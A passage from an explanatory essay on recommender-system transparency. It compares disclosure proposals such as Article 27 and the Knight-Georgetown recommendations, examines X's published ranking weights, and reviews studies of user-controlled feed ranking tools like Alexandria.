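Minnesota passed a law in 2024 that comes closer to requiring disclosure of the target. Platforms must explain how they weigh content quality and users' stated preferences against engagement, and must disclose every experiment on more than 1,000 users. A system that runs thousands of experiments a year could therefore generate far more reports than anyone would read.

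### The Knight-Georgetown proposals

Moehring and colleagues propose more selective disclosure. Platforms would publish their input data, the approximate weights, their metrics for long-term value to users, and those they use to judge the teams that build the recommender system. They would also publish the combined results of their long-term holdouts, including retention, user surveys and measures of harm. The table compares these proposals with Article 27.

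| What an outsider needs | Article 27 | Knight-Georgetown proposals |
|---|---|---|
| North star metric | Not explicitly required | Metrics for long-term value and for judging teams |
| Candidate signals | Main parameters in use | All input data in use |
| Selection rule | Not explicitly required | Reward function, but not how the company chose it |
| Constraints | Not explicitly required | No specific duty |
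| Version history | Not explicitly required | No specific duty |
| Long tests | Not required | Public results and an independent audit |

The team metrics may be the most useful item to publish for automated systems. It is no longer safe to assume, as Moehring and colleagues do, that people ultimately choose the weights in every recommender system. People do still choose what counts as success, and a team whose bonuses depend on daily users will probably give its tuning program the same goal. In an agent-run system, the equivalent of the team metrics is the list of metrics and guardrails in the prompt. Outsiders would learn more from that list than from weights that may change the next week.

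Companies could object that exact weights are trade secrets, so the proposals ask only for each weight's quartile, meaning whether it falls in the top quarter, the next quarter and so on. This can hide important changes. When Facebook cut the weight of an emoji reaction from five times that of a like to four times in 2018, the weight may well have stayed in the same quartile. The cut to zero for the "angry" reaction would have been easier to see.

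Companies could also make a weight look small by changing its units. For example, a value model that gives 0.6 points per minute of predicted viewing also gives 0.01 points per second, which looks like a much lower weight. Moehring and colleagues would multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its signal. If predicted viewing times have a standard deviation of 2 minutes, or 120 seconds, the result is 1.2 in both cases.

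This correction can understate how much a rare signal matters on some posts. Suppose an angry reaction is worth 5 points and a like is worth 1, and their predicted probabilities have standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.1. The published figures would be 0.05 for anger and 0.1 for likes, so anger would appear to matter half as much. But on a post with a 10% chance of each, anger would contribute 0.5 points and likes only 0.1. Outsiders would also need to know how much each signal contributes to the scores of posts where it is strongest.

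The proposals require a platform that trains its ranking model on a reward to explain how it constructed the reward function. Such an explanation might contain little. YouTube's paper, for example, leaves out the measurement behind the new factor. A company could also publish one set of team metrics and use another, so Moehring and colleagues want independent auditors to check them.

Auditors would have to check the holdouts too. A company could neglect the models that serve the holdout group, which would make its new system look better than it is. The proposals call for freezing the holdout group's experience at the start of each year while retraining basic models as usual. With a learned ranking function, the company and the auditor would have to agree on which parts to freeze and which to keep retraining. The sensible choice is probably to freeze the reward and the constraints and let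 the model keep learning from new data.

American courts might strike down even these limited disclosure requirements. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making platforms disclose their moderation policies on subjects such as hate speech. Moehring and colleagues drafted their core proposals with this problem in mind but don't claim that courts would uphold them.

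### What X's published code reveals

X has gone further than these proposals in one respect by publishing ranking code. xAI's accompanying description gives the form of the value model but not the weights, so readers can learn which actions count but may not be able to work out which of two posts will rank higher.

When Twitter published ranking code in 2023, its documentation gave a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5, a reply that the author then engaged with 75, and a report −369. One expected reply therefore counted as much as 27 expected likes. Because the weights were published, critics can question this specific ratio on the grounds that people also reply to posts that make them angry.

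But according to the same documentation, Twitter periodically adjusted the weights to optimise for platform metrics, which it didn't name. The published weights were the result of that tuning at one point in time. Someone who had all of them could explain why a post ranked where it did that month, but couldn't tell whether Twitter had tuned them for daily users, viewing time or satisfaction.

Reproducing the ranking would also require the trained models and the data on each user, which together produce the predicted chance of a reply. A change in the training data can alter a feed without changing the published formula. Code is more useful for checking specific claims, such as whether the system contains a rule that boosts a particular account, provided that the company runs the code it publishes.

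The strongest evidence about X's effects came from experiments that compared feeds, rather than from reading X's code. The two methods work best together, because an experiment can detect a harm and researchers can look in the code for a signal to examine.

### Letting users set the weights

Another approach is to give users some control over the target, so they depend less on the company's choice. *Alexandria*, by Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), is a browser extension that re-ranks X according to values the user selects. The researchers started with 145 values from six published frameworks, removed those that a program couldn't judge from a single post, and merged those that usually occurred together. This left 78 values, including wisdom, humour and tolerance.

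The extension collects about 70 posts from the user's For You feed. A language model rates each post 0, 1 or 2 on every value the user has selected. The extension then multiplies each rating by the user's weight for that value and adds up the results. If someone gives wisdom a weight of 1 and spam a weight of −0.5, a post rated 2 on both gets a score of 2 − 1 = 1. The process takes five to ten seconds. A platform's value model also uses a weighted sum, but here the terms describe the post and the user sets the weights.

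In interviews, 10 of 12 participants preferred the full library to a single framework. The researchers then gave 257 people ten minutes with the tool. The 44 who had the full library used an average of 38 values each, about 49% of the total. More than 60% of the values appealed to fewer than half of these users, which supports offering a long list. But the language model agreed with human raters on whether a value was present only 81.2% of the time. At that rate, about seven of the 38 ratings for each post would differ from the human raters' judgement.

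Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tested whether people can tell when a feed is ranked to follow their wishes. The researchers ran two experiments on X users in 2025, using 19 values from a well-known psychological theory, such as caring, achievement and tradition. In the first, 141 people compared their normal feed with one ranked by a value they held strongly, without knowing which was which. They correctly identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

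In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders from −1 to 1. Those who changed one slider later recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one. If people guessed whenever they couldn't tell the difference, the two groups actually recognised their feed in about 45% and 23% of trials, respectively. More control therefore made it harder for people to check whether the system was following their settings. A platform that offered many sliders could ignore some of them without most users noticing.

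The order of the value-based feeds was almost unrelated to X's order, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current algorithms don't reflect what users want. However, their method ignores X's ranking except to break ties, and a random order would also have a correlation of about zero. The low correlation shows that the sliders changed the feed a lot, but it doesn't show whether users were better off.

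Both tools could only reorder posts that X's algorithm had already selected, so the company's target still determined which posts were available. The participants were also paid to try the tools in short sessions. Neither study shows whether people would keep using the tools or be more satisfied after several months.

Bluesky already lets users subscribe to different feed algorithms, X and Instagram have chronological feeds, and most large services have a "not interested" button or something similar. On most platforms represented at the 2024 workshop, at most a few percent of users use ranking controls. Moehring and colleagues report that few people use alternative feeds either, partly because the feeds are hard to find, and that existing controls often seem to have little or no effect. One person who tried Alexandria said that marking posts as "not interested" on existing platforms had only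 a temporary effect.

Low use of an alternative feed doesn't prove that people are happy with the default. A chronological feed favours accounts that post constantly, so someone may try it, dislike it and return to the default. Moehring and colleagues warn that platforms could then present this as a preference for engagement-based ranking, even though they had never offered users a good alternative. The researchers would require platforms to offer at least one option that they had optimised for long-term value to users.

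Better options would still reach few people if users had to switch them on. If 3% of users chose a feed that halved their exposure to harmful posts, and their exposure had been average before, average exposure across the platform would fall by only 1.5%. Moehring and colleagues therefore want platforms to give minors a feed optimised for long-term value by default, or a non-personalised one if the platform doesn't know what serves them. Where the law allows it, they would make the long-term-value feed the default for everyone.
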